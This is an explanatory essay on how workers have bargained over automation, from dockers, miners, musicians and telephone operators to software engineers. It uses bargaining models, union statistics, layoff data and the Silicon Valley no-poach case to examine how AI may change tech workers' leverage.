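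The dockers who stayed did well. Consumer prices roughly doubled between 1960 and 1977, while the hourly cost of a docker's labour almost quadrupled. But the total wage bill rose only from $98 million to $187 million, slightly less than inflation. Employers moved nearly three times as much cargo for about the same real spending on labour, and far fewer people shared the money.

### Coal miners

John L. Lewis, who led the United Mine Workers from 1920 to 1960, welcomed machines more openly than any other major union leader of the period. He preferred that the industry employ fewer miners on good wages than many in poverty. The union had enormous leverage in the 1940s because coal heated homes, powered railways and fuelled steel mills. During a strike in 1946, the federal government seized the mines and signed an agreement with Lewis that created a welfare fund, funded by a levy of five cents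 per ton of coal. By 1952 the levy had risen to 40 cents.

After signing a national contract in 1950, the miners' union let companies mechanise freely and hardly ever called national strikes. In return, miners received some of the highest industrial wages in the country, pensions of $100 a month and medical care, including ten new hospitals in Appalachia.

Soft-coal mines employed about 416,000 people in 1950 and about 169,000 in 1960. Coal output fell by about a fifth as railways switched to diesel and households to oil and gas, which would have eliminated about 80,000 jobs if output per worker had not changed. Most of the other 167,000 or so jobs disappeared because output per miner rose sharply, through machinery and the closure of inefficient mines.

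The bargain left out the miners who lost their jobs, even though they had been members when the union made it. A pension required 20 years' service, which many laid-off men did not have. The fund also ran short of money as coal output fell and claims grew. In 1960 it withdrew medical cover from miners who had been out of work for more than a year, and soon afterwards it cut pensions to $75 a month. The levy on tonnage was still well designed in one respect, because it did not shrink with the workforce as contributions based on wages would have.

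### Musicians

Film soundtracks put thousands of cinema musicians out of work in the late 1920s. In August 1942 James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, ordered members to stop making records, because each record they made could replace live players in a dance hall or radio studio. Hollywood's screenwriters made a similar complaint in their 2023 strike, when they objected to AI systems trained on their scripts.

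The recording ban gave the musicians limited leverage, because record companies had stockpiled recordings beforehand and could still record singers, who mostly belonged to other unions, with choirs in place of bands. Even so, Decca settled in September 1943, and the two largest companies, RCA Victor and Columbia, held out only until November 1944. The companies agreed to pay a royalty on each record sold, from a quarter of a cent to five cents depending on its price, into a union fund that hired musicians to play free public concerts. The union gave up little in return except the ban, but it did not win any limit on playing records in public.

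In 1947 Congress barred employers from paying into funds that a union alone controlled. The fund survived in a new form after a second recording ban in 1948, when the companies agreed to pay into one run by an independent trustee. The new fund still pays for free concerts today, but most of the work it offered was occasional, so it could not replace steady jobs in theatres and radio orchestras.

Here the money went to musicians whom records had displaced, rather than to those who still had work making records. Studio players resented this. In 1958 a group of Los Angeles recording musicians set up a rival union, partly because the federation had sent the fund money that they regarded as their own earnings.

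### Telephone operators

Telephone operators had no comparable bargain. In 1920 they were among the largest groups of working women in the United States, connecting each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, then replaced them city by city with mechanical switches that let customers dial for themselves. Company unions had taken over from the operators' independent ones in the early 1920s, so the women had no union of their own to demand terms for accepting the switches.

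Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared US cities that switched to dial telephone service before 1940 with similar cities that had not. They used family trees posted online by amateur genealogists to follow about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, because many women changed their surnames when they married.

Existing operators lost the most. Ten years later, those in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to still be operators than those elsewhere. Those aged 26 or over at the start were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The women who still had work were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than those of their counterparts in other cities. Feigenbaum and Gross also cite a 1933 government survey of 78 displaced operators. A year later, 18 worked for the telephone company again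 and 33 had jobs elsewhere, many after a spell of unemployment and on lower pay.

Later entrants did better. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as a city switched, but the proportion of young women with jobs did not change noticeably. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed any before, and more became waitresses. The occupations open to the youngest, aged 16 to 20, paid about 2 per cent less. Because operator jobs were only a small part of young women's employment, the study cannot rule out a modest fall in the number who found work. It also cannot rule out wage changes of up to 10 per cent either way. The recovery also depended on the wider economy, since young women's employment fell after the switch in cities that the Great Depression hit hardest.

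Little of the gain seems to have reached customers. When AT&T introduced dial service, it usually asked regulators for higher telephone charges, citing the cost of the new equipment.

### What the bargains had in common

In most of these cases, workers with jobs accepted the machines in return for concessions, and people who might have entered the trade later had no say. A union answers to its current members, who vote on the contract. Cutting jobs only as people retire also suits both the union and the employer, because the people who lose from it are not yet part of the negotiations. The printers' bargain fits this pattern best, and the dockers' fits it fairly well.

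Lewis won the miners high wages and a welfare fund but no job guarantee, so most of the men who were working when the union accepted the machines lost their jobs within a decade. By contrast, the musicians' union used its power to help people who had already lost work, which angered some of its employed members.

The bargains may not have made entrants worse off. A young person who wanted to be a printer in 1980 would have found few openings whether or not existing printers had job guarantees, because computers had removed most of the work. The telephone study suggests that older, experienced workers suffer the most when no one protects them, and that newcomers can often move into other occupations if the economy is growing. On that evidence, protecting incumbents was a reasonable priority for a union. But entrants got no share of the savings, which went to employers, customers and existing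 workers.

Timing mattered as much as organisation. The dockers negotiated before containers had transformed their ports, and the miners negotiated while the country still depended on coal. The printers waited until a newspaper had shown that it could publish without them. They still won lifetime jobs, but only for workers in a trade that was already close to disappearing.

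## When does bargaining together win more than bargaining alone?

The dockers and printers won more together than any member could have won alone, but not every group of workers can. Whether workers gain by bargaining jointly depends mainly on how easily they can do one another's work.

*Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) models a firm that has to reach agreement with two groups of workers. The groups first choose whether to organise jointly or separately. They form a joint union if they are substitutes, meaning that one group can do much of the other's work, and separate unions if they are complements, meaning that each needs the other to be productive.

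A worker's demands are limited by what the firm would lose if that worker left. Suppose two programmers both know a bank's payment system. If one leaves, the other can keep it running, so neither can demand much alone. If both leave, the system stops, so they can demand more together. Now suppose one engineer writes the software for a medical scanner and another designs its chips. The manufacturer can't sell the scanner if either leaves, so each can bargain over nearly the whole value of the product. A joint union could threaten that loss only once, so the two engineers may win less by bargaining together.

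### Bargaining one by one

*Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1996) models a firm that bargains with each employee individually. Employees can quit and the firm can dismiss them, so either side can reopen an agreed wage at any time before production starts. Each worker splits the surplus equally with the firm. The firm cannot bring in outsiders at this stage, for instance because new staff need training. If it loses a worker, it must renegotiate with the rest, who can demand more if they are now covering for the person who left.

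The wages that nobody can improve by renegotiating match the shares given by the Shapley value, a method of dividing a joint product that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. If the firm and its workers arrived one at a time, each party's share would be the output its arrival adds, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. A worker who arrives before the firm adds nothing, because there is nothing yet to work with.

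### An example with two engineers

In this invented example, a firm employs two equally skilled engineers who would earn nothing elsewhere. Before AI, its yearly output is 0 with neither engineer (V0), 60 with one (V1) and 100 with both (V2).

If the firm had only one engineer, the firm and the engineer would split 60 equally, leaving the firm with 30. A firm with two engineers therefore falls back on 30 if it loses one. If each engineer earns w, the firm earns 100 − 2w, so keeping an engineer is worth 100 − 2w − 30 to it. An equal split sets this equal to w, so w = 23.3. The engineers get 46.7 between them and the firm gets 53.3.

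The Shapley value gives the same answer. The three parties can arrive in six orders. An engineer adds 60 in the one order where they arrive directly after the firm and before their colleague, 40 in the two orders where they arrive last, and nothing in the three orders where they arrive before the firm. The average is (60 + 2 × 40) ÷ 6, or 23.3.

The engineers' combined pay is therefore:

- bargaining alone: V2 − (V0 + V1 + V2) ÷ 3
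- in a union that splits the surplus equally with the firm: (V2 − V0) ÷ 2

| Case | V0 | V1 | V2 | Combined pay alone | Combined pay in a union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | 60 | 100 | 46.7 | 50 |
| Interchangeable: AI lets one engineer do nearly everything | 0 | 110 | 120 | 43.3 | 60 |
| Dispensable: AI does most of the work unaided | 90 | 115 | 120 | 11.7 | 15 |
| Specialists: the engineers need each other | 0 | 20 | 100 | 60 | 50 |

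Two engineers win more as a union than separately whenever the first adds more to the firm's output than the second. The gain is one sixth of the difference. Before AI, the first engineer adds 60 and the second adds a further 40, so the union raises their combined pay by 3.3, or about 7 per cent.

When the engineers become interchangeable, output rises from 100 to 120, but their combined pay falls if they bargain alone, because the firm would lose only 10 if either of them left. A union would raise their pay by 38 per cent. The specialists would lose a sixth of their pay by joining one. In *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts*, an early draft of their work, Stole and Zwiebel (1993) also find that employees in larger workforces gain from a union if each additional worker adds less output than the one before, and lose if each adds more.

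Segal (2003) gives a more general rule for groups of any kind. Members gain from joining forces if the other parties to the bargain make them less necessary to one another, and lose if the other parties make them more necessary. With two engineers, the only other party is the firm, but in a large company colleagues matter too. For example, two specialists who need each other have less to gain from bargaining separately if a third person can stand in for either of them.

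The example assumes that workers get half of every surplus. With the more typical share of one tenth, the interchangeable engineers would get a total of 3.8 bargaining alone and 12 in a union, so organising would triple their pay. The union would still win more than individual bargaining in the first three rows of the table and less in the last.

The order in which people negotiate can also matter. Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2018), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, found an error in Stole and Zwiebel's proof that bargaining with workers strictly in turn produces the Shapley value. The first worker to bargain gets more than the Shapley value, because paying them an extra dollar leaves less to share with the next worker, whose wage then falls. With two workers, the firm therefore loses only 50 cents by giving the first another dollar. They also show that workers do get the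 Shapley value if anyone who rejects an offer goes to the back of the queue.

If the firm in the example bargained strictly in turn, the engineers' combined pay before AI would be 52.5, slightly more than a union would win. The interchangeable engineers would still get only 48.8, compared with 60 in a union. The case for a union before AI is therefore fragile, while the case for one among interchangeable engineers is fairly robust. (The correction does not cover the specialists, because the proof assumes that each extra worker adds less than the last.)

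### Interchangeable or dispensable

The union's formula does not contain V1, the output of one engineer working without the other. A tool that lets engineers cover for each other therefore weakens them as individuals but not as a union, so AI that makes engineers interchangeable raises the value of organising. What a union can win does depend on V0, the output of the firm without any engineers. AI that makes all the engineers dispensable raises V0, which reduces the leverage of a union as well as that of engineers bargaining alone. In the example, the union would win 15, down from the 50 it could have won before AI, although the firm produces more.

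Estlund (2023), a legal scholar, argues that workers have lost power partly because employers have found more ways to replace them with other workers or machines. A union can do a lot about competition between its members, but much less about machines that can do the work without them.

AI coding tools could strengthen or weaken the case for bargaining together. An assistant that lets a website developer also handle databases lets specialists cover for one another, so a team that had good reason to bargain separately now has reason to organise. A system that turns a written request into finished software makes the whole team less necessary, which reduces what a union could win. If AI makes engineers interchangeable some time before it makes them dispensable, a union would be most useful in between.

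AI may not make all workers in an occupation dispensable at the same time. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models workers who differ in how competent they are and how well they coordinate, and who each earn whatever the highest-bidding firm will pay. In one scenario, as AI improves, the workers whose strength is production leave employment. Those who are better at coordinating keep their jobs and earn more than they could elsewhere, but their wages fall too.

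### Hiring and replacement

Real firms choose how many people to employ, and a firm that bargains with workers individually has a reason to hire too many. Stole and Zwiebel's 1993 draft gives an example in which one worker produces 6, two together produce 7, and each could earn 2 elsewhere. With one worker, the wage is 4 and the profit is 2. With two, each worker earns 2.33 and the profit rises to 2.33. The second worker adds only 1 to output, less than the 2 they could earn elsewhere, but the firm gains because hiring them lowers the first worker's pay. A union that took half of the surplus at any headcount would remove this incentive, since the firm would earn 2 with one worker and only 1.5 with two.

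In the model, the firm keeps hiring until pay falls roughly to the outside wage, which would leave individual bargainers with almost none of the surplus. Brügemann and colleagues point out that this result assumes hiring is free. If hiring is costly, the firm stops sooner and workers keep some of the surplus.

A firm can also put pressure on its staff by offering too few posts. *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers* (Abreu and Manea, 2024) studies a seller who negotiates with buyers one at a time but can supply only some of them, so each buyer risks getting nothing. Applied to a firm that has one post for two equal engineers, the paper's formula gives the firm the entire surplus. In the interchangeable case, a firm that could commit to a single post would keep all 110, compared with 76.7 if it employed both engineers. The commitment might not be credible, because the firm would give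 up 10 of output, but that loss is small. A union of both engineers would prevent the firm from playing them off against each other.

Unions do not stop employers from cutting jobs, however. Bryson and White's *Unions, Within-Workplace Job Cuts and Job Security Guarantees* used a 1998 survey of British workplaces and found that unionisation made both job cuts and job security guarantees more likely. The link with job cuts may exist partly because many of the industries where unions were strong were shrinking anyway. But even if a union wins higher pay, as the formula predicts, some of its members may lose their jobs.

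The example also leaves out people who could replace the engineers. *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023) models a firm that can break off talks with one worker and start again with an unemployed one, after a delay that depends on how long vacancies take to fill. Workers who bargain alone should therefore do worse when there are many applicants.

The threat of replacement weakens unions too. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1938 Mackay Radio decision allows employers to permanently replace workers who strike over pay. *Coase's Paradox* (Harris, 2002) describes this as a large exception to the right to strike. In the interchangeable case, if replacements could produce 80 and would work for almost no pay, the union would win only 20 instead of 60. Engineers who know a firm's systems well are harder to replace, at least until newcomers can learn those systems quickly with the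 help of AI.

### Strikes and free-riding

In the example, the engineers lose no pay because they never have to carry out their threat to stop work. Before AI, a one-month strike would cost them 4.2 in lost pay, more than the 3.3 a year they gain from a union. In the interchangeable case, a strike would cost them 5, but they gain 16.7 a year. Strikes are therefore a poor investment for workers who already do nearly as well bargaining alone.

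The threat must also be believable, which depends on how long each side can go without income. Avenancio Leon, Piccolo and Pinto (2023), in *Resilience in Collective Bargaining*, find that unions' finances respond to right-to-work laws, which let people covered by a union contract refuse to pay the union. They conclude that resilience, the ability to endure a long dispute, is key to understanding how collective bargaining sets wages.

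Refusing to pay is an example of free-riding, or benefiting from a collective effort without contributing to it. The two interchangeable engineers have little reason to free-ride, because if either stayed out, the union would collapse and each would lose 8.3 a year. In a firm with 1,000 engineers, one person's membership hardly affects the union's strength, and the contract usually covers members and non-members alike. Each engineer would do best if the others paid the dues and took the risk of organising. If enough engineers reason this way, no union forms, even though all of them would be better off with one.

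Unions can also raise pay at firms that do not have them. Some of these firms raise wages to discourage their staff from organising, and their workers can use the option of a union job when they negotiate. *The Impact of Unions on Non-union Wage Setting* (Green, Sand and colleagues, 2026) finds that the weakening of these effects played an important part in lowering US wages between 1980 and 2010. These effects make unions more valuable to workers as a whole than a comparison of union and non-union pay suggests, but they also reduce each person's incentive to help build one.

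Strikes create a stronger temptation to make a separate deal. Suppose the interchangeable engineers are on strike for a contract that pays them 30 each. One engineer can produce 110 alone, so the firm could offer one of them 40 to come back. That engineer would earn 10 more than under the contract, and the firm would keep 70 instead of 60. The other would get nothing, and might then offer to do the job for less than 40. Before AI, the firm could not have made such an offer, because one engineer could produce only 60, less than the 75 that the firm and that engineer would have received together under the union contract. Interchangeable engineers therefore have the most to gain from a union, but their union is also the easiest to break.

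### Unequal skills

Engineers also differ in ability. Suppose a strong engineer could produce 100 alone and a weaker one 40, and together they produce 120. Bargaining separately, they would get 43.3 and 13.3. A union would raise their total pay from 56.7 to 60, but if it split this equally, the strong engineer would get 30, much less than by bargaining alone. If it split the total into 45 and 15, both would gain. A union that wants the support of the most productive staff may therefore have to let pay vary with skill, for example by negotiating minimum rates and leaving individuals free to ask for more.

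Differences between occupations can split a union. Upmann and Müller (2013), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, find that when unions bargain over jobs as well as pay, at least one of two groups does better with its own union, whether the groups are substitutes or complements. A joint union can leave one group earning no more than the market wage while the other gets a large premium. They point to Germany, where pilots and hospital doctors broke away to negotiate separately and train drivers fought the national railway for almost a year to win the same right.

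Their result appears to contradict Horn and Wolinsky's, but it assumes that the firm cannot operate without at least some workers from each group. That assumption fits pilots and cabin crew better than two programmers who can do each other's jobs. In a technology company, it might fit engineers and support staff, who could have good reasons to organise separately from each other even if the engineers have good reasons to organise together.

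## Why do well-paid tech workers have little bargaining power as individuals?

In 2025, 3.7 per cent of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs belonged to a union, compared with 10.0 per cent of all employees. Another 0.7 per cent worked under a union contract without joining. Together, about 285,000 of the country's 6.5 million programmers, data analysts and similar workers could bargain as a group, including the New York Times software staff who went on strike in 2024. The rest negotiated individually or took what the employer offered.

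The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). The pay columns cover full-time workers only.

| Occupation or industry | Union members | Union coverage | Median weekly pay, members | Median weekly pay, non-union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 10.0% | 11.2% | $1,404 | $1,174 |
| Computer and mathematical jobs | 3.7% | 4.4% | $1,665 | $2,045 |
| Architecture and engineering jobs | 6.4% | 7.7% | $2,083 | $1,921 |
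| Legal jobs | 7.3% | 8.5% | $1,791 | $1,984 |
| Professional and technical services industry | 1.3% | 2.0% | $1,772 | $1,882 |
| Finance and insurance industry | 1.0% | 1.4% | $1,358 | $1,603 |

Union members in computer jobs earned 19 per cent less than their non-union counterparts. The figures do not adjust for employer, region or experience, so they do not show that unions lower pay. Many members probably work for governments and universities, which pay less than software companies. In architecture and engineering, union members earned 8 per cent more than non-union workers. Even without a union, workers in computer jobs had median pay 74 per cent above that of non-union employees overall.

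### The threat to quit

Tech workers mostly won raises by leaving or showing that they could. An engineer with an offer from a rival could ask their employer to match it, and employers often raised pay in advance to stop staff from answering recruiters. Workers could do this without union dues, a strike or agreement among colleagues. It suited well-paid people in particular. Lachowska and colleagues found in Washington State that their pay responds to outside offers.

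A worker's threat to quit depends on whether other firms are hiring. Engineers at a company that cuts jobs can go to competitors, unless the whole industry is cutting. Suppose an engineer earns $180,000 a year and could earn $20,000 more elsewhere after a two-month search. Quitting without an offer costs $30,000 in lost pay, which the higher salary makes up in 18 months. If the search takes eight months, the loss is $120,000 and takes six years to make up. A manager who knows this can refuse a raise at little risk. But a strike reduces the employer's output whether or not other firms are hiring, although a slump also makes replacements easier to find.

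For more than a decade, low interest rates had let technology companies hire well ahead of their profits. As rates rose from near zero in early 2022 to above 5 per cent by mid-2023, investors wanted profits sooner. Meta announced 11,000 layoffs in November 2022. In January 2023 Amazon announced 18,000, Google 12,000 and Microsoft 10,000. An engineer at one of these companies would normally have looked for work at the other three, but they were cutting jobs too.

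Managers became tougher as resignations became less of a risk. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, cut about half the staff within days and told the rest to commit to long hours or leave. Mark Zuckerberg declared 2023 Meta's "year of efficiency". Amazon ordered its office staff to work on site five days a week from January 2025. In 2021, staff who disliked such terms could have expected several other offers.

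The Twitter layoffs also broke up an attempt to organise. Jacobin's *Reckoning With the Failures of Tech Worker Organizing* (2026) describes how a group of employees called the Starlings quietly built support for a union from early 2022. The cuts fell heavily on teams where the group had organisers, and the staff directory went offline. The Starlings were unlucky in their timing, but tech workers face a general problem because few engineers see a reason to organise while job offers are plentiful. Once offers dry up, they have to start from nothing under an employer that is already cutting jobs.

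Technology companies were still cutting jobs four years later. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 178,450 job cuts announced by US technology companies between January and November 2026, 16 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. Announced cuts across all industries fell by 41 per cent, and technology accounted for about a quarter of them. *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (Free Press Journal, 2026) gives a lower worldwide figure from the tracking site Layoffs.fyi, 123,305 by early September, which already exceeded the site's total for all of 2025. *Google Joins The Surge Of Tech Layoffs* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that Google offered staff money to leave in November, as Microsoft and Oracle had done before it.

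These are gross figures, and firms that cut jobs also fill others. Meta considered moving 7,000 employees into AI work during its 2026 layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026). Employers in other industries also need programmers, and US employers' announced hiring plans were up 36 per cent for the year. 虎嗅网's *大厂疯抢AI人* (2026), a report on the same pressures in China, predicts that programmers will move from the largest companies to smaller ones and to traditional industries. If that happens elsewhere, a laid-off engineer will usually find another job, but often for less pay, and the pay in that next job sets the engineer's outside option.

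### What makes leaving costly

Leaving a job is hard even when other firms are hiring. Economists use the word monopsony for an employer's power to pay less without losing most of its staff. Equitable Growth's *Wage and employment implications of U.S. labor market monopsony* puts the share of workers who quit after a modest pay cut at only 10 to 20 per cent. In a perfectly competitive market, all of them would quit. Several features of tech jobs make leaving even harder.

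Large technology companies pay much of their compensation in shares, which employees typically receive in instalments over four years. An engineer who joins with a grant worth $400,000 and leaves after 18 months will have received $150,000 of it and will forfeit the unvested $250,000. If the share price has doubled, the forfeited shares are worth $500,000. Rivals often made up this loss with grants of their own while they were competing for staff, but few need to when few firms are hiring. A fall in the share price reduces the loss from leaving only because it reduces the engineer's pay.

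Employees of private companies usually cannot sell their shares until an outsider offers to buy. Large companies sometimes hire a start-up's founders and leading researchers without buying the start-up. The options of ordinary staff may then be worth nothing, as 宁明亮Seerning (2026) points out in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese essay on AI pay.

Work visas weaken a worker's position most directly. The H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, depends on a job with a sponsoring employer, and around two thirds of approved petitions in recent years were for computer-related work. A holder who loses the job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, get a different status or leave the country. Holders can change employers, but the new employer has to file a new petition, and the move can set back an application for permanent residence. Even with six months' savings, an H-1B holder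 may have to accept a bad offer that a citizen with the same savings could reject. Mass layoffs make this worse because the 60 days start for many people at once.

Non-compete clauses bar workers from joining or starting a competitor for some time after they leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that 36 per cent of computer and mathematical workers have one, although the sample is small and the true share could be anywhere from 27 to 46 per cent. *Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2021), a survey of 11,505 people, puts the share across the whole labour force at about 18 per cent. Only a tenth of employees had negotiated over the clause. About a third first saw it after accepting the job, by which time many had presumably turned down other offers. The clauses are common even in states that do not enforce them, and a worker who does not know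 that the clause is unenforceable may stay put anyway.

In 2015 Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers but left them legal for everyone else (Fortune, 2015). *Locked In?*, by Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, found that the ban raised job mobility by 11 per cent and the pay of new hires by 4 per cent. It also found that, over the eight years after starting a job, tech workers in a state with average enforcement held about 8 per cent fewer jobs and earned 4.6 per cent less in total than similar workers in a state that does not enforce the clauses. For someone on $150,000 a year, that is a loss of about $55,000. The comparison between states is weaker evidence than the Hawaii ban, because California does not enforce non-competes and its technology pay may have grown faster for other reasons. A Texas court struck down a federal ban on non-competes in August 2024, before it took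 effect.

Arbitration clauses make workers take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Since the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in Epic Systems v. Lewis, employers can also use them to stop employees from bringing claims as a group. That restriction matters most when each person has lost too little to justify hiring their own lawyer. Google dropped compulsory arbitration for its employees in 2019, a few months after thousands of them walked out over its handling of sexual misconduct. One employee asking for the same change would have had much less effect.

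Most US employees also work at will, so either side can end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. The agreed salary therefore binds neither side for long, as in Stole and Zwiebel's model, in which a firm bargains with each worker separately. But when an engineer leaves a company with 1,000 engineers, the company loses a thousandth of its engineering staff, while the engineer loses their whole salary. Federal law requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs but does not require severance pay.

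Workers struggle to bargain when they don't know what their colleagues earn. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on AI pay in China, describes a dinner at which researchers tried to guess the raise of a colleague who had changed companies. The highest guess was 50 per cent, but the colleague's pay had tripled from one million yuan to three million, and everyone at the table reconsidered their own worth. US law protects most private-sector employees who discuss pay, though not supervisors, so pay secrecy there is largely custom. Pay websites and state laws requiring salary ranges in job advertisements have helped, but advertised ranges can be wide and often leave out shares.

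Companies also get much of their labour through staffing agencies. In 2019 Google had more temporary and contract workers than direct employees. Contractors usually receive no shares, and the client company can end their assignments without announcing a layoff. The agency is normally their legal employer, so the company that directs their work and sets its budget rarely has to negotiate with them. A ready supply of contractors also gives the company more alternatives when it negotiates with its own staff.

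### The Silicon Valley no-poach agreements

The best evidence of employers' power over skilled tech workers comes from illegal agreements among the employers. From at least 2005 to 2009, Adobe, Apple, eBay, Google, Intel, Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar secretly agreed not to compete for one another's staff. Chief executives and board members made the agreements, and some recruiting departments kept written lists of people they could not approach. IZA World of Labor's *Employer market power in Silicon Valley* (2022) recounts that when a Google recruiter contacted an Apple employee, Steve Jobs complained to Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive. Schmidt replied that the company would dismiss the recruiter within the hour, and Jobs answered with a smiley face. California law gave workers unusual freedom to change jobs, and the agreements took some of it away without their knowledge.

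A whistleblower alerted the US Department of Justice, which began to investigate in early 2009, and the agreements ended that year. The companies settled the government's case without admitting guilt.

Gibson (2024), in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, used this sudden end to estimate how much pay the agreements had cost workers. Gibson used difference-in-differences, which compares how pay changed at the eight firms with how it changed at other technology firms over the same period. If pay at the eight was lower than elsewhere during the agreements and caught up once they ended, the size of the catch-up is an estimate of the harm. Gibson used the end of the agreements rather than their start because the investigation forced the companies to end them, whereas the companies had chosen when to start, perhaps for reasons that also affected pay.

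The data came from Glassdoor, a website where employees report their salaries. Each report gives the employer, job, location and years of experience, so the study could control for differences in pay between jobs and firms, and for changes in each job's pay over time. An earlier summary, Gibson (2021), in *Policy Brief*, covers reports by full-time employees from 2007 to 2018 and lists Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco as the most common comparison firms.

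The agreements reduced salaries at the eight firms by 5.6 per cent on average. The salary gap began to close after 2009 and had disappeared by 2012. Stock bonuses also fell, by roughly 40 to 48 per cent in the 2021 versions of the study, but few people reported them, so that figure is much less certain. Employees of the eight firms also rated their pay and career opportunities lower while the agreements lasted. Their ratings of senior leadership hardly changed, which fits the view that most of them did not know about the agreements.

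Self-reported salaries on Glassdoor match other pay records well. *Employer market power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2019 draft) cites research in which average pay by industry on Glassdoor had correlations of 0.87 and 0.9 with two standard US data sources. It also finds that the salaries of three employees who sued differed from the Glassdoor averages for the same jobs by only $693 on average. Bonuses and shares match much less well.

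The data begin in 2007, when many of the agreements were already in force, so they cover the recovery in pay but not the original fall. Gibson's estimate of 5.6 per cent could be too high, because Apple and Google grew exceptionally fast after 2009, which might have raised their salaries anyway. It could also be too low, because the agreements may have reduced pay at firms that never joined but faced less competition for staff as a result. The estimate is well within the range found by the plaintiffs' expert in the later lawsuit, who had much fuller pay records and estimated losses in total pay of between 1.6 and 20.1 per cent depending on the firm and year, with most between 1.6 and 10 per cent.

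The expert's report counted 109,048 affected employees with combined earnings of $52 billion. If those earnings were 5.6 per cent below what they should have been, the employees would otherwise have received about $55.1 billion. They therefore lost at least $3.1 billion, or around $28,000 each over five years, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction*. This is a minimum because it leaves out shares, bonuses and the time people wasted on applications that could not succeed. The companies paid $435 million in damages, about 14 per cent of that amount.

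The lawsuit did not cover everyone in Gibson's calculation, so that comparison needs qualifying. About 64,000 employees of Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe were seeking $3 billion when the companies first agreed to settle, and the sum could have risen to $9 billion at trial, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Silicon Valley's No-poaching Case* (2014). At $28,000 each, these employees lost about $1.8 billion, and the four companies paid $415 million, or 23 per cent of that, so the agreements were profitable on either measure.

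These workers were in a stronger position than most. Some 88 per cent had a degree, their skills were useful to many employers, and the industry was growing over the long run, although the last two years of the agreements fell in a recession. They still lost about 5.6 per cent of their pay to an arrangement that a handful of executives maintained by email. That loss is modest next to their salaries, which suggests that competition from firms outside the agreements protected most of their pay. Such competition usually exists, which is a reason to rely on the threat to quit, but employers can weaken that competition, and workers who each negotiate alone may never find out.

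### Why many engineers have not wanted a union

Engineers who distrust unions have reasonable arguments, mainly that software pay varies widely with performance. A strong engineer may earn several times as much as a weaker colleague with the same job title, partly through shares that managers award individually. Unions have often narrowed such differences, which would cost the strongest engineers money.

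The objection is weaker against contracts that set only minimum rates, as those of Hollywood actors and writers do. In arts, entertainment, sport and media, where talent matters at least as much as in software, union members' median pay was $2,032 a week, compared with $1,387 for people without a union. The gap exists partly because successful actors are more likely to be union members than struggling ones. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that unions cannot work where pay depends on talent.

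A second argument is that, for roughly two decades before 2022, most software engineers could improve their pay by changing jobs. The Hawaii study suggests that mobility does raise pay. A union would have charged them dues for something they already had. Many also owned shares in their employer or hoped to found a company, so they had reasons to think like owners. Relying on job changes instead of a union was sensible given what they knew at the time, but it gave them no protection if something went wrong.

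Tech workers' attitudes to unions may be changing. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) describes Silicon Valley's white-collar staff as largely detached from organised labour but finds that AI and politics are giving some of them new reasons to join. One Google product manager became an organiser in the Tech Workers Coalition because of the company's role in the war in Gaza, a motive that has little to do with pay.

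### Star researchers

A small group of AI researchers has done very well by bargaining alone. In July 2025, reports emerged that Meta was offering signing payments of up to $100 million to build a new laboratory. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, confirmed that Meta was making offers to OpenAI's staff. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the reports were accurate and called the price cheap for the value such people create. Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. The exact sums are uncertain, but nobody disputes that they were very large.

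Individual bargaining power in tech depends mostly on scarcity. Matt Ward, who leads recruitment at the coding company Cursor, describes looking for the 50 people in the world who can do a particular job well and pursuing them relentlessly, according to IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026). Cursor once bought a candidate an unusual stringed instrument after learning that they had trained as a violinist. In China, a headhunter told 智能涌现 that only about 200 people in the country could lead the training of a large AI model. One training experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, so a researcher who prevents a single failure may save the company several years of their salary.

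Pay depends more on rival bidders than on negotiating skill. Suppose a researcher is worth $30 million a year to one laboratory and $25 million to another. The second laboratory can offer up to $25 million, which becomes the researcher's outside option. Even with a bargaining share of one tenth, the researcher gets $25 million plus a tenth of the remaining $5 million, or $25.5 million. That is 85 per cent of the researcher's value to the first laboratory. An equally brilliant researcher whom only one company wanted would get far less.

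These researchers also use the threat to leave more freely than anyone else. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, left after 27 years to found a company with three colleagues. Google tried and failed to keep them, then planned to invest in the new company and sell it computing services, according to *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026). *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that more than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's largest internet companies over the past year, with top packages reaching 20 million yuan ($2.78 million). High pay has not always kept people from leaving. 宁明亮Seerning cites a count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

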